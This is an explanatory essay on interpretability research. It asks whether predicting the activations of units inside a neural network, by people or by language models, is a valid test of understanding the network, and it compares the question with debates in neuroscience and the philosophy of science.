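# Whether Predicting Unit Activations Is the Right Test of Understanding a Neural Network

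## How the activation-prediction test works

An activation-prediction test measures how well an explanation of one internal part of a neural network helps someone predict how strongly that part will respond to new inputs. The predictor was originally a person, but since 2023 it has more often been a language model. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use the test to compare methods of explanation and to score how interpretable a network is. Many readers treat that score as a broader measure of how well anyone understands the network.

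Researchers need a test of this kind because nobody has a blueprint of a trained network to check an explanation against. Developers choose an architecture and a training process, and training then sets the millions or billions of weights that determine what the network computes. Developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers can still treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check whether its predictions come true.

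### Units, activations and explanations

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each element of a layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any part of a network that can have its own meaning and yields one number per input. Neurons are units, and so are the channels of a convolutional network, a type used for much of image recognition in the 2010s. A channel applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Averaging the grid gives one activation for the whole image.

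Suppose a channel activates strongly on photographs of dogs' snouts and weakly on nearly everything else. There are two common ways to show this to a person. The simpler is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the channel most, which are called its natural exemplars. The other is feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximize the channel's activation. On its own, this procedure produces something close to noise, so its designers add constraints that favour smoother, more natural-looking pictures. Critics have wondered how much of the resulting picture reflects the channel and how much reflects the constraints. An explanation can also be a plain sentence, such as "responds to the snouts of dogs".

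For Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, the goal of an explanation is a human-interpretable approximation of the function from the input to a unit's activation. The test follows almost directly from that goal. Someone uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations on a set of inputs, and the predictions are compared with the actual activations. This definition covers what makes the unit active but not the effects of its activation.

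Researchers proposed testing explanations by prediction before they applied the idea to single units. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and has to say how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, later reversed the counterfactual task, so that the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the model's output. This was easier to run at scale than asking people to invent their own edits.

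Activation prediction is forward simulation in which the person predicts the activation of one unit inside the model instead of the model's output. This change is easy to miss because the task looks the same to the participant. It matters because a doctor or a safety engineer usually cares about the output, which a unit in the middle of a network may affect a great deal or very little.

In experimental psychology and throughout the work on activation prediction, a forced choice has two options, exactly one of which is correct, so a participant who guesses will be right half the time. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" differently, for a task in which people pick the better of two explanations and there is no correct answer.

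Whether activation prediction is the right test of understanding is a question of construct validity, a concept from psychology. A test has construct validity to the degree that its score measures what people say it measures. A vocabulary quiz can give the same person the same mark every week and still be a poor measure of intelligence, because the marks track schooling. Doshi-Velez and Kim granted that the interpretability evaluations of their day had face validity, a weaker property that means looking reasonable to the people involved. The construct validity of an activation-prediction test depends on what people claim its score measures. The claim that it measures how well a picture helps people guess a channel's response is far more modest than the claim that it measures how well they understand the network.

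### People predicting a vision network

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to try the test on units in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Feature visualization was a popular tool by then, and its users had built long investigations on it, but sceptics doubted that the pictures represented the inner workings of a network at all. The Tübingen group proposed to settle at least part of the dispute by measuring whether the pictures helped people predict a unit's activations.

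The experiments used InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs and that the inventors of the visualization method had themselves studied at length. Participants sat in a darkened booth, 60 centimetres from a screen. In each trial, eighteen reference images for a single channel appeared along the sides of the screen, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two more photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the query that also activates the channel strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 to show their confidence. There was no time limit. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the next trial used a different channel. Participants without a technical background heard a less technical description of the task, in which the strongly activating pictures were the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

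The references were synthetic images from feature visualization in some blocks of trials and natural exemplars, which the researchers had meant as a modest baseline, in others. The queries were always photographs. To select them, the researchers ran the 50,000 photographs of a standard validation set through the network and sorted them by the channel's average activation. The weakly activating query came from the bottom 20. The strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110, counted from the top, after a small coding error, which the group reports, changed which photographs the experiment used. Both queries were within 0.25% of one end of the list. The researchers chose extremes because they wanted the best performance people could reach, as an approximate upper bound on how helpful the explanation could be.

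Ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 channels, 36 sampled at random and nine hand-picked because they looked interpretable. Participants chose correctly on 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. With natural references they were also more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. With no references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If we make the simplifying assumption that participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it on about 64% of trials with synthetic references and about 84% with natural ones, a gap of about 20 percentage points rather than 10.

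A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied participants' expertise and the number of reference images they saw. Participants again did better with natural images than with synthetic ones, by 91% to 72% when they had all eighteen references and by 73% to roughly 65% when they had only a single strongly activating image. Contrary to their expectations, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the 10 experts and the 13 lay people. With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference, so the result suggests only that expertise does not help much. If lay people do about as well as specialists, researchers can run the test on crowdsourcing platforms, as a later study did for nine vision models. Hand-picked channels were not significantly easier than random ones.

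One might object that natural references had an unfair advantage, since the queries were natural photographs from the same extremes. The group replied that people mostly want explanations of a network's behaviour on natural inputs, so the test ought to use them. That seems right as a defence of the comparison, but it does not explain how the participants arrived at their answers. When the group looked through individual channels afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not say why they had.

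The study came with three caveats that later uses of the method have tended to omit. Forward simulation is only one way to measure how informative an explanation is, and it doesn't support judgements about other uses, such as comparing different networks. The accuracy figures come from a set-up tuned for peak performance and may not hold for queries with less extreme activations. The study also examined only one method of feature visualization, and others might do better or worse.

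### A language model predicting a language model

Human participants are slow. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, has 307,200 neurons, and a person working full time would need about two and a half years to get through them at one minute each. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, then the strongest model from their employer, OpenAI, for the whole job.

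Their procedure uses models in three roles. The subject is the model under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer, GPT-4, receives passages of text and one neuron's activation on every token (a word or a piece of one), then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the description and some further text, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Comparing these predictions with the true activations gives the score. Atkinson and Feucht add in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), that the researchers ran the subject on 50,000 text excerpts and showed the explainer only the 20 with the strongest activations, having found that these led to better explanations than random excerpts did.

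The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient. Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the actual activations, around 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when they move in opposite directions.

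In an invented example of the arithmetic, the text is "She paid ten euros today", each word is one token, and the explanation is "amounts of money". The true activations and the simulator's guesses both happen to average 3.

| Token | True a | Predicted p | a − 3 | p − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| paid | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| ten | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
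| euros | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| today | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |

The products add up to 45. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the true activations and 48 for the predictions, and the square root of 56 × 48 is about 51.8, so the score is 45 / 51.8, or 0.87. The score is high even though the simulator put the peak on the wrong word, because its high predictions fell in the right region of the sentence. If the explanation were "acts of buying" instead, the simulator might predict 8 for "paid", 2 for "ten" and 5 for "euros", with zeros elsewhere. These are the same five numbers in a different order, but the products now add up to only 15, and the score drops to 0.29.

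Doubling every prediction, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change r, so the score depends on the pattern of highs and lows and not on the absolute level. The square of r is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.87 therefore corresponds to about three quarters of the variation, and a score of 0.3 to only 9%.

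In practice, the sum runs over the pooled tokens of many passages, as Chen (2026) explains in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, based on OpenAI's released code. The choice of passages matters because most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample of text may contain hardly anything for the simulator to predict. OpenAI's released scoring sets therefore mix passages on which the neuron is most active with random ones. This is called top-and-random scoring.

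Most explanations scored poorly. According to the summary OpenAI published under the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Chen recomputed the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and found an average of 0.160, so GPT-4's simulation captured at most a few percent of the variation on a typical neuron. Scores were also lower in later layers and for larger subject models. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, but the team said they didn't do well either.

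These results can't be compared directly with the 82% and 92% of the vision study. A participant in a forced choice only has to put two very different inputs in the right order, whereas the simulator has to predict the activation on every token, including the many on which the unit barely activates. But the two tests have the same structure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng collected the evaluation methods of 19 studies, including the simulation score, and showed that nearly all can be written as a comparison between the unit's activations on a set of inputs and somebody's judgement of how far the explanation applies to each input. The studies differ in who judges, which inputs they use, and what formula they use for the comparison.

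OpenAI, like the Tübingen group, openly lists the limitations of its method. The method describes a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text, but doesn't cover the neuron's effects later in the network. A high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, not a mechanism, so it could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It overwrites the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. This test took a lot of compute, and the team found that correlation tracked it reasonably well, so they mostly used correlation, which later researchers also adopted.

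### Current use

In 2025 and 2026, researchers test neurons less often and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more often. SAEs are auxiliary models that re-express a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) extended the explain-and-score procedure to millions of features and supplemented the original simulation task with yes-or-no tasks that appear to need less compute. In detection, a judge model receives the explanation and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens fit the explanation.

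The new tasks were introduced partly to address a weakness of simulation. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains open tools for this work, considers simulation scoring too lenient towards explanations that are too broad. It gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it is not.

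The procedure is now routine enough that papers describe it in an appendix. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, both to write each explanation and to pick out the passages on which the feature should be active. The interpretability score was the agreement between these picks and the true labels, measured for up to 1,000 features per autoencoder. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores scoring runs by several commercial and open models next to the explanations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activation prediction for half of its evaluation and tests the feature's effect on the model's output in the other half. In that second test, a judge must use the explanation to recognise which of three sets of texts the model produced while the researchers amplified the feature.

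Some evaluations still use people. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers label whether a described concept appears in an image, then estimated how well the labels correlate with a vision neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Labelling every image for one neuron and one explanation would have cost about $600. By choosing the most informative images and using a better way to combine the workers' noisy answers, the team cut the cost of its full comparison from $108,000 to $720.

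Most of these scores are used to rank types of SAE or to rank explainers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough for that. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effect of these choices with that of changing the SAE. The choices affected scores more than the SAE did, on every metric and for both language models tested. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A feature that ranked among the ten most interpretable on one draw was only slightly more likely than chance to do so on the next.

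This finding concerns reliability, meaning whether a measurement repeats, and van der Ben and colleagues say that they did not study validity. But a score that doesn't repeat cannot be a valid measure of any lasting property of a feature. Averages over hundreds of features were much more repeatable than the scores of individual ones, so the finding mainly weakens claims about particular features and comparisons between papers that used different pipelines.

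*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a good score a modest reading. The score is evidence that an explanation predicts a feature's behaviour on fresh examples better than an uninformative baseline would, relative to a given set of texts, explainer and judge.

### From a high score to an understood network

The ambitious reading requires much more. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Prediction is certainly part of understanding on this definition, but this means predicting the network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms. Their review lists predicting activations as one of several ways to check a hypothesis about a component. Whether successful prediction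 should count as understanding at all is a philosophical question, and someone who thinks it should not won't be persuaded by any score.

Grant that it can count, and suppose that a team reports excellent scores for the units of some network. To conclude that the team understands the network, one still has to accept something like the following:

1. The predictions were right because the explanation conveyed what the unit responds to.
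2. What the explanation gets right on the test inputs, it also gets right on the other inputs the network will receive.
3. Knowing what activates a unit brings with it knowledge of what the unit contributes to the network's output.
4. Knowledge of units, taken one at a time, adds up to knowledge of how the network computes.

For some units, all four of these may well be true. But each is a separate empirical claim, and a high score is direct evidence only for the first, and only in part.

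Choosing the right photograph is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. A person can choose it because it shares a colour or texture with the references, without knowing what the channel detects. Automated judges have a similar problem. Chen found that on much of the stored scoring data, a mechanical rule that ignores the explanation does better than the language models that use it.

Applying the results of either original study to other inputs requires a large extrapolation. Borowski and colleagues took their queries from the photographs, out of 50,000, that activated a unit most and least strongly. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write its explanations from the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that activated a unit most strongly. Nearly all the inputs a network handles fall between such extremes.

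The test does not measure what a unit contributes to the model's output. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that is active on full stops might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get a perfect score in either case, but someone who wanted to change how the model capitalizes would not know whether to modify this neuron. The score would also be the same if the neuron had almost no effect on the output.

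The last step, from understanding single units to understanding the whole network, assumes that units are the right pieces to study. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things and one feature is spread over many neurons. Even with the right pieces, a list of what each one responds to leaves out how they work together.

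Some researchers skip the early steps and test explanations at a later stage. Some edit a unit and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Others ask people to predict what the whole model will do, or plant a fault in a model and check whether an explanation helps an auditor find it. These tests are closer to what the network's users care about. However, they also produce scores, and an auditor may find the fault without any help from the explanation.

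## Whether accurate prediction amounts to understanding

Suppose an explanation of a unit let any reader predict its activation exactly on every possible input. Real explanations fall far short of this, but imagining a perfect one lets us set aside practical doubts about scores and ask whether the reader would understand the unit.

Philosophers of science have argued over versions of this question for decades, as have neuroscientists, who also record from single units and try to predict what will activate them. On balance, their arguments suggest that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, and that people can understand something without being able to predict its behaviour. Prediction could still be a good test, just as thermometers are useful to doctors even though some ill people have a normal temperature and some healthy people have a raised one.

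### The case for prediction

Much of the case for using prediction as a test of understanding comes from dissatisfaction with earlier methods. These typically built intuition, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that seemed "important" to a network's decision. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that this had in some cases produced illusory progress and misleading conclusions. They wanted hypotheses that an experiment could show to be false.

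Someone who looks at nine photographs that activate a channel and notices a dog's snout in each may feel that they understand the channel. They would feel the same whether or not they were right. Having them predict the channel's response to new photographs can show whether they are wrong, and by how much. Prediction scores also allow comparisons that nobody could make by looking at pictures. For instance, Borowski and colleagues used their participants' scores to find that natural photographs helped them more than synthetic images did.

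Prediction also sets a minimum standard for understanding. A person who does no better than chance at predicting what activates a unit has a weak claim to understand it, however good their explanation sounds. Sometimes prediction is itself the goal. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would rather have a model that predicts who will get dementia than one that explains why people get it.

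These are good arguments for testing explanations by prediction, but not for predicting activations in particular. Leavitt and Morcos also called for causal hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which applies their standard to current work, sets three conditions for a falsifiable claim about a fault in a model: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening, and clear criteria for success or failure. A simulation score meets only the third.

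### A table with every answer in it

Someone with a table listing one unit's activation on every possible input to a network would get a perfect score on any test of predicting that unit's activations. But if you asked her why the unit is active on "ten" and inactive on "today", she could only read out the two rows. She wouldn't know what, if anything, the inputs with high activations have in common.

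Nobody could build this table, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different passages of just ten tokens. The example still matters because the network itself is a compact device that gives all the same answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on an input and read off the activation of any unit. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat this as the central paradox of the field. Researchers know everything about a network at the level of its arithmetic, and can measure or alter any part of it exactly, yet they don't understand it. Interpretability research would be unnecessary if perfect prediction were enough for understanding.

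Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, calls such a predictor an oracle, a term borrowed from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They deny that an oracle would count as a scientific theory, however accurate it was, because scientists want to understand how the predictions come about.

Defenders of the test can fairly object that participants never get a table. They get eighteen images or one sentence, and something that short can predict thousands of activations only by using a regularity in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, meaning a description that is shorter than the data but lets someone reproduce it. But they add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. So a limit on length rules out the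 table, but passing the test still doesn't guarantee understanding.

### Barometers

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm. Holding the needle in place won't prevent the storm, because the drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Someone who knew only the barometer could forecast quite well without knowing why storms happen.

An explanation can predict a unit's activations well and still be wrong. Suppose a channel responds to mown grass, and in the test photographs most of the grass has a dog on it and nearly all the dogs are outdoors. "Dogs" is then a short, readable explanation that predicts the channel well, but a photograph of a dog on a sofa would show that it is wrong, because the channel would not respond.

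A limit on length would not rule out "dogs", which is about as short as an explanation can be. Testing on a wider range of inputs would help, because the correlation between dogs and grass holds in one collection of photographs and fails in others. An explanation that relies on such a correlation, as a barometer does, would eventually lose points on a test that covered every input, although the table would not. The barometer argument therefore counts against high scores on a limited set of inputs, and every real test uses a limited set.

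Accurate predictions in neuroscience can rely on signs that don't cause the outcome. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, points out that an algorithm might predict the relief from the side effects. A patient who takes a painkiller for the headache should still get relief from the Parkinson's symptoms, which shows that the headache was only a sign of that relief.

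### Understanding without prediction

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, because engineers understand it completely, from how it fetches instructions to the layout of each transistor. Yet no engineer could say which of its 3,510 transitors will be on a million clock ticks into *Donkey Kong* without running a simulator, and the one used in the paper was too slow to play the game for any reasonable time. It would be odd to conclude from this that the engineer doesn't understand the chip.

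The same thing could happen with a unit in a language model. Imagine one that is active on the nth word of a text whenever n is a prime number. That explanation is complete and leaves nothing about the unit's responses to discover. Now ask a participant whether the unit is more active on word 7,913 or word 7,919. Most people would have to guess. (It is 7,919, since 7,913 is 41 × 193.)

The engineer and the participant could both predict correctly, given enough time and paper, but so could anyone who had the network's weights and did the arithmetic. Being able to predict correctly in this way therefore can't be what distinguishes the people who understand. Chirimuuta reports a better criterion, one of intelligibility, which De Regt takes from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing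 exact calculations. The engineer easily meets this criterion, because she can say at once that cutting a carry line in the chip's adder will spoil the sums that need that carry and no others.

By this criterion, a low score on an activation-prediction test may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but hard to apply. The criterion also gives a reason to prefer the crude forced choice to the simulation score, because the forced choice requires only a rough sense of what the unit does.

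### The same dispute in neuroscience

*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) states that the "ultimate test of our knowledge of the visual system is prediction", meaning prediction of neurons' responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural scenes. The standard models of the time computed a neuron's firing rate by passing a weighted sum of the pixels through a simple function. One such model of a retinal cell explained 81% of the variance in its response to a new sequence of flickering light, though accuracy would fall quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed, such as its contrast. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, models explained about 40% of the variance that any model could explain during natural vision.

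Bruno Olshausen, one of the review's contributors, had estimated with David Field how much of V1 this left unexplained. Electrodes tend to find the most active neurons, so researchers may have missed up to 60% of the population. For the neurons they did study, models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance. Explaining 40% of the variance in 40% of the neurons accounts for 16% of V1's function, which leaves about 85% unexplained. The estimate is meant to lower the field's confidence, but it still uses predicted variance as the measure of understanding. Elsewhere in his contribution, Olshausen asks instead for a theory of how the cortex solves the problems of vision. Because V1 neurons respond to edges, many researchers concluded that their purpose is to detect edges, but filters designed the same way can't find even the simple outline of an object.

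In the following decade, deep networks trained to recognize objects made better predictions possible. Researchers found that a weighted sum of a network's units could predict a real neuron's responses to new images. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design synthetic images for particular sites in V4, a later visual area, in macaque monkeys, much as feature visualization does for a channel. Some of these images drove a site's activity above the highest level that natural images had produced. The team called this kind of control an important test of understanding, but acknowledged that there are other views.

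Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, accept the progress in prediction and control but don't think it amounts to an explanation. Matching a weighted sum of artificial units to a neuron doesn't show that the two systems recognize objects by the same steps, and attempts to locate particular operations in particular parts contradict one another. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think the question in their title is badly posed. Even if two researchers agree on the facts, one who requires an accurate account of the causal structure will say no, while one who accepts a simplified model that gives some insight may say yes.

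More worryingly, Chirimuuta claims that accuracy and understanding trade off against each other in the models of neural coding she studies. With an old weighted-sum model, a scientist can tell without calculating that more light in the excitatory part of a neuron's receptive field will raise its response. A deep network predicts much better, but the function it has learned is spread over its connection weights, where nobody can read it. If something similar holds for explanations of units, the highest-scoring explanation won't always give the reader the best understanding. A paragraph with a dozen exceptions could outscore the short explanation "amounts of money" but leave the reader with a poorer grasp of the unit.

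These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows how the brain works, so nobody can check which methods lead to the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings are known. They treated each transistor's switching on as if it were a neuron firing, and plotted how often it happened against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and an experimenter could have used this to predict their activity fairly well. But none of the five transistors they display has anything directly to do with the brightness of the pixel. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game the chip was running.

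Jonas and Kording are careful to note that a chip isn't a brain or a neural network. But it has far fewer parts than either, and only one kind of transistor, so one would expect it to be easier to analyze with these methods.

They drew on Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio. By their account, Lazebnik thought we understand a system when we can repair it after it breaks. This is quite different from predicting what its parts do. We can predict a burnt-out component perfectly, since it does nothing, but to repair the radio we have to know what the component was supposed to do.

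### What else understanding might need

Carl Hempel, who wrote the classic modern account of scientific explanation, held that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. This is close to equating explanation with prediction, and critics soon noticed that a falling barometer also gives reason to expect a storm but doesn't explain it. Much of the later literature is about what else an explanation needs.

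One candidate for what understanding adds to prediction is the ability to answer what-if questions, such as what would happen if we held the needle still. Another is generality. Astronomers predicted the motions of the planets for a thousand years with epicycles, circles turning on circles. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares this with a recent network that learned to predict simulated orbits without uncovering the laws behind them. Unlike a list of orbits, the law of gravity also covers tides and falling apples.

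Many philosophers also require an account of the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the result. For example, a unit that is active on triangles with three equal sides might compare the sides or the angles. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so both accounts predict the same activation for every possible triangle, but at most one is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction for whole networks. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

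A defender of prediction has a good reply, that these additions are themselves predictions. Answering a what-if question means predicting the result of an intervention, and generality means predicting successfully on unfamiliar kinds of input. For mechanism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations an explanation implies at each layer match the network's real ones. We could find out how the triangle unit works by predicting the activations of the units that feed into it. *Trading places* reports a similar idea from statistics, that a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes.

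The reply is mostly good advice about evidence, because if a supposed piece of understanding made no difference to any prediction, nobody could check whether anyone had it. But the reply doesn't justify the activation-prediction test, because that test doesn't include the extra predictions, such as those about a unit's effect on the output.

The reply also does not rule out the oracle. Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Some of those 385 stopped only *Donkey Kong*, though no transistor has the function of running that game. Someone with the resulting list could answer 3,510 what-if questions correctly without knowing what any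 transistor does.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the first experiment gave a misleading picture of what the region contributes.

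One could extend the test to interventions on pairs of parts, then on triples, and so on. The number of combinations grows exponentially. With only 300 units, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose which ones to silence, too many for anyone to memorize the effects. A person who reads a page about a network and then correctly predicts the effects of interventions drawn at random from all these combinations has almost certainly grasped how it is organized, and it's hard to see what more a philosopher could require.

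The argument depends on the predictor being a person with a limited memory and a short text to work from. A copy of the network would also answer all those questions if run with the units in question switched off. A language model that predicts activations from a one-sentence explanation falls between the person and the copy. It brings vast knowledge to the sentence, so it may predict the unit well even when a researcher learns nothing from the same sentence.

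## How a correct answer can come without understanding the unit

The two photographs in a forced choice come from opposite extremes of the channel's activation, so they usually differ in almost every respect. A participant who has just looked at nine dogs' snouts will choose the photograph with a dog in it. She would choose the same one if the channel responded to fur, to wet noses or to the blurred backgrounds of pet portraits. Her answer would be correct in every case, so it can't show which feature she has in mind, or whether she has noticed anything beyond "that one looks more like the others".

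An experimenter can learn more by making the two options nearly identical.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square 90 pixels wide (40% of the image's width) over a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants studied nine strongly activating reference images and were asked which copy activates the unit more. Both copies had the same general look, so participants had to judge which part of the photograph mattered for the unit's activation.

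The group reasoned that anyone who understands what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how an intervention will change its activation. The task also gave feature visualization another chance after natural photographs had outperformed it. Its supporters say it isolates what a unit responds to, whereas natural photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside it. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which one the unit responds to.

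In the experiment, 323 crowd workers completed more than 12,000 trials on 18 units of InceptionV1 that the group had also used in its first experiment. Each worker was assigned one of five conditions: synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, natural exemplars blurred outside the patch that most affects the unit, or no references. Workers who saw references had to get every trial in a practice block right before they could start, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed the attention checks.

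Workers chose correctly on 68% of trials with feature visualizations (67% in the paper's results section), 66 to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with none. Only the no-reference group differed significantly from the others. Feature visualizations cut errors by a fifth, from 40% of trials to 32%. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

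The workers without references knew nothing about the unit and still beat chance. They could have done so by assuming that a network responds to whatever is conspicuous in a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues tested rules of this kind. Always choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible gives the correct answer 63% of the time, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform patch, such as a piece of blue sky.

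The figure for the object rule may even be too low. Three of the authors judged by eye which copy left more of the main object visible, and coin flips decided the trials with no clear answer, about a third of the total. The 63% is the average of their three scores. A majority vote among them gives 70%, which is slightly above the best group of workers but within the margin of error. A person could therefore match the best result in the experiment without looking at any of the references.

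Someone who understood a unit perfectly well might still score far below 100%, because the task is hard for some reasons that have little to do with understanding. The square has a fixed size and may cover only part of what the unit responds to, and with some photographs the two copies activate the unit almost equally. Accuracy rose with the difference in activation. Workers did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but were close to chance on most.

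But these difficulties affected every group, and they don't explain why references improved so little on guesswork. In the earlier experiment, on a set of units that included these 18, people with natural references chose correctly 92% of the time. Their ability to choose between two photographs mostly didn't come from knowing which part of a photograph the unit responds to.

### A newer kind of visualization

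The visualizations, which came from a method published in 2017, could be to blame. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement called MACO. Any image can be split into waves of light and dark, each with a strength and a position. The older method adjusts both, and on large modern networks it puts too much strength into the finest waves, which people see as noise. MACO fixes the strengths at their averages over natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which matter more for recognizing objects.

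Fel and colleagues ran the covered-square task on three networks to see whether the new MACO images help people. They analysed answers from 174 participants, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. One group saw visualizations made by the older method, two saw MACO images (one with a mask that fades out unimportant regions, one without), and a control group saw no visualizations.

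Both MACO groups beat the control group and the group with the older images. Compared with no images, MACO roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer with the mask and multiplied them by 2.5 without it. These figures are converted from the log-odds differences in the paper. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 75% of the time with the mask and about 79% without it.

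The disappointing result of 2021 held for the older method but not for feature visualization in general. This time, the older method did not differ significantly even from showing nothing. No group saw natural exemplars, so the study leaves open whether synthetic images can beat ordinary photographs on this task.

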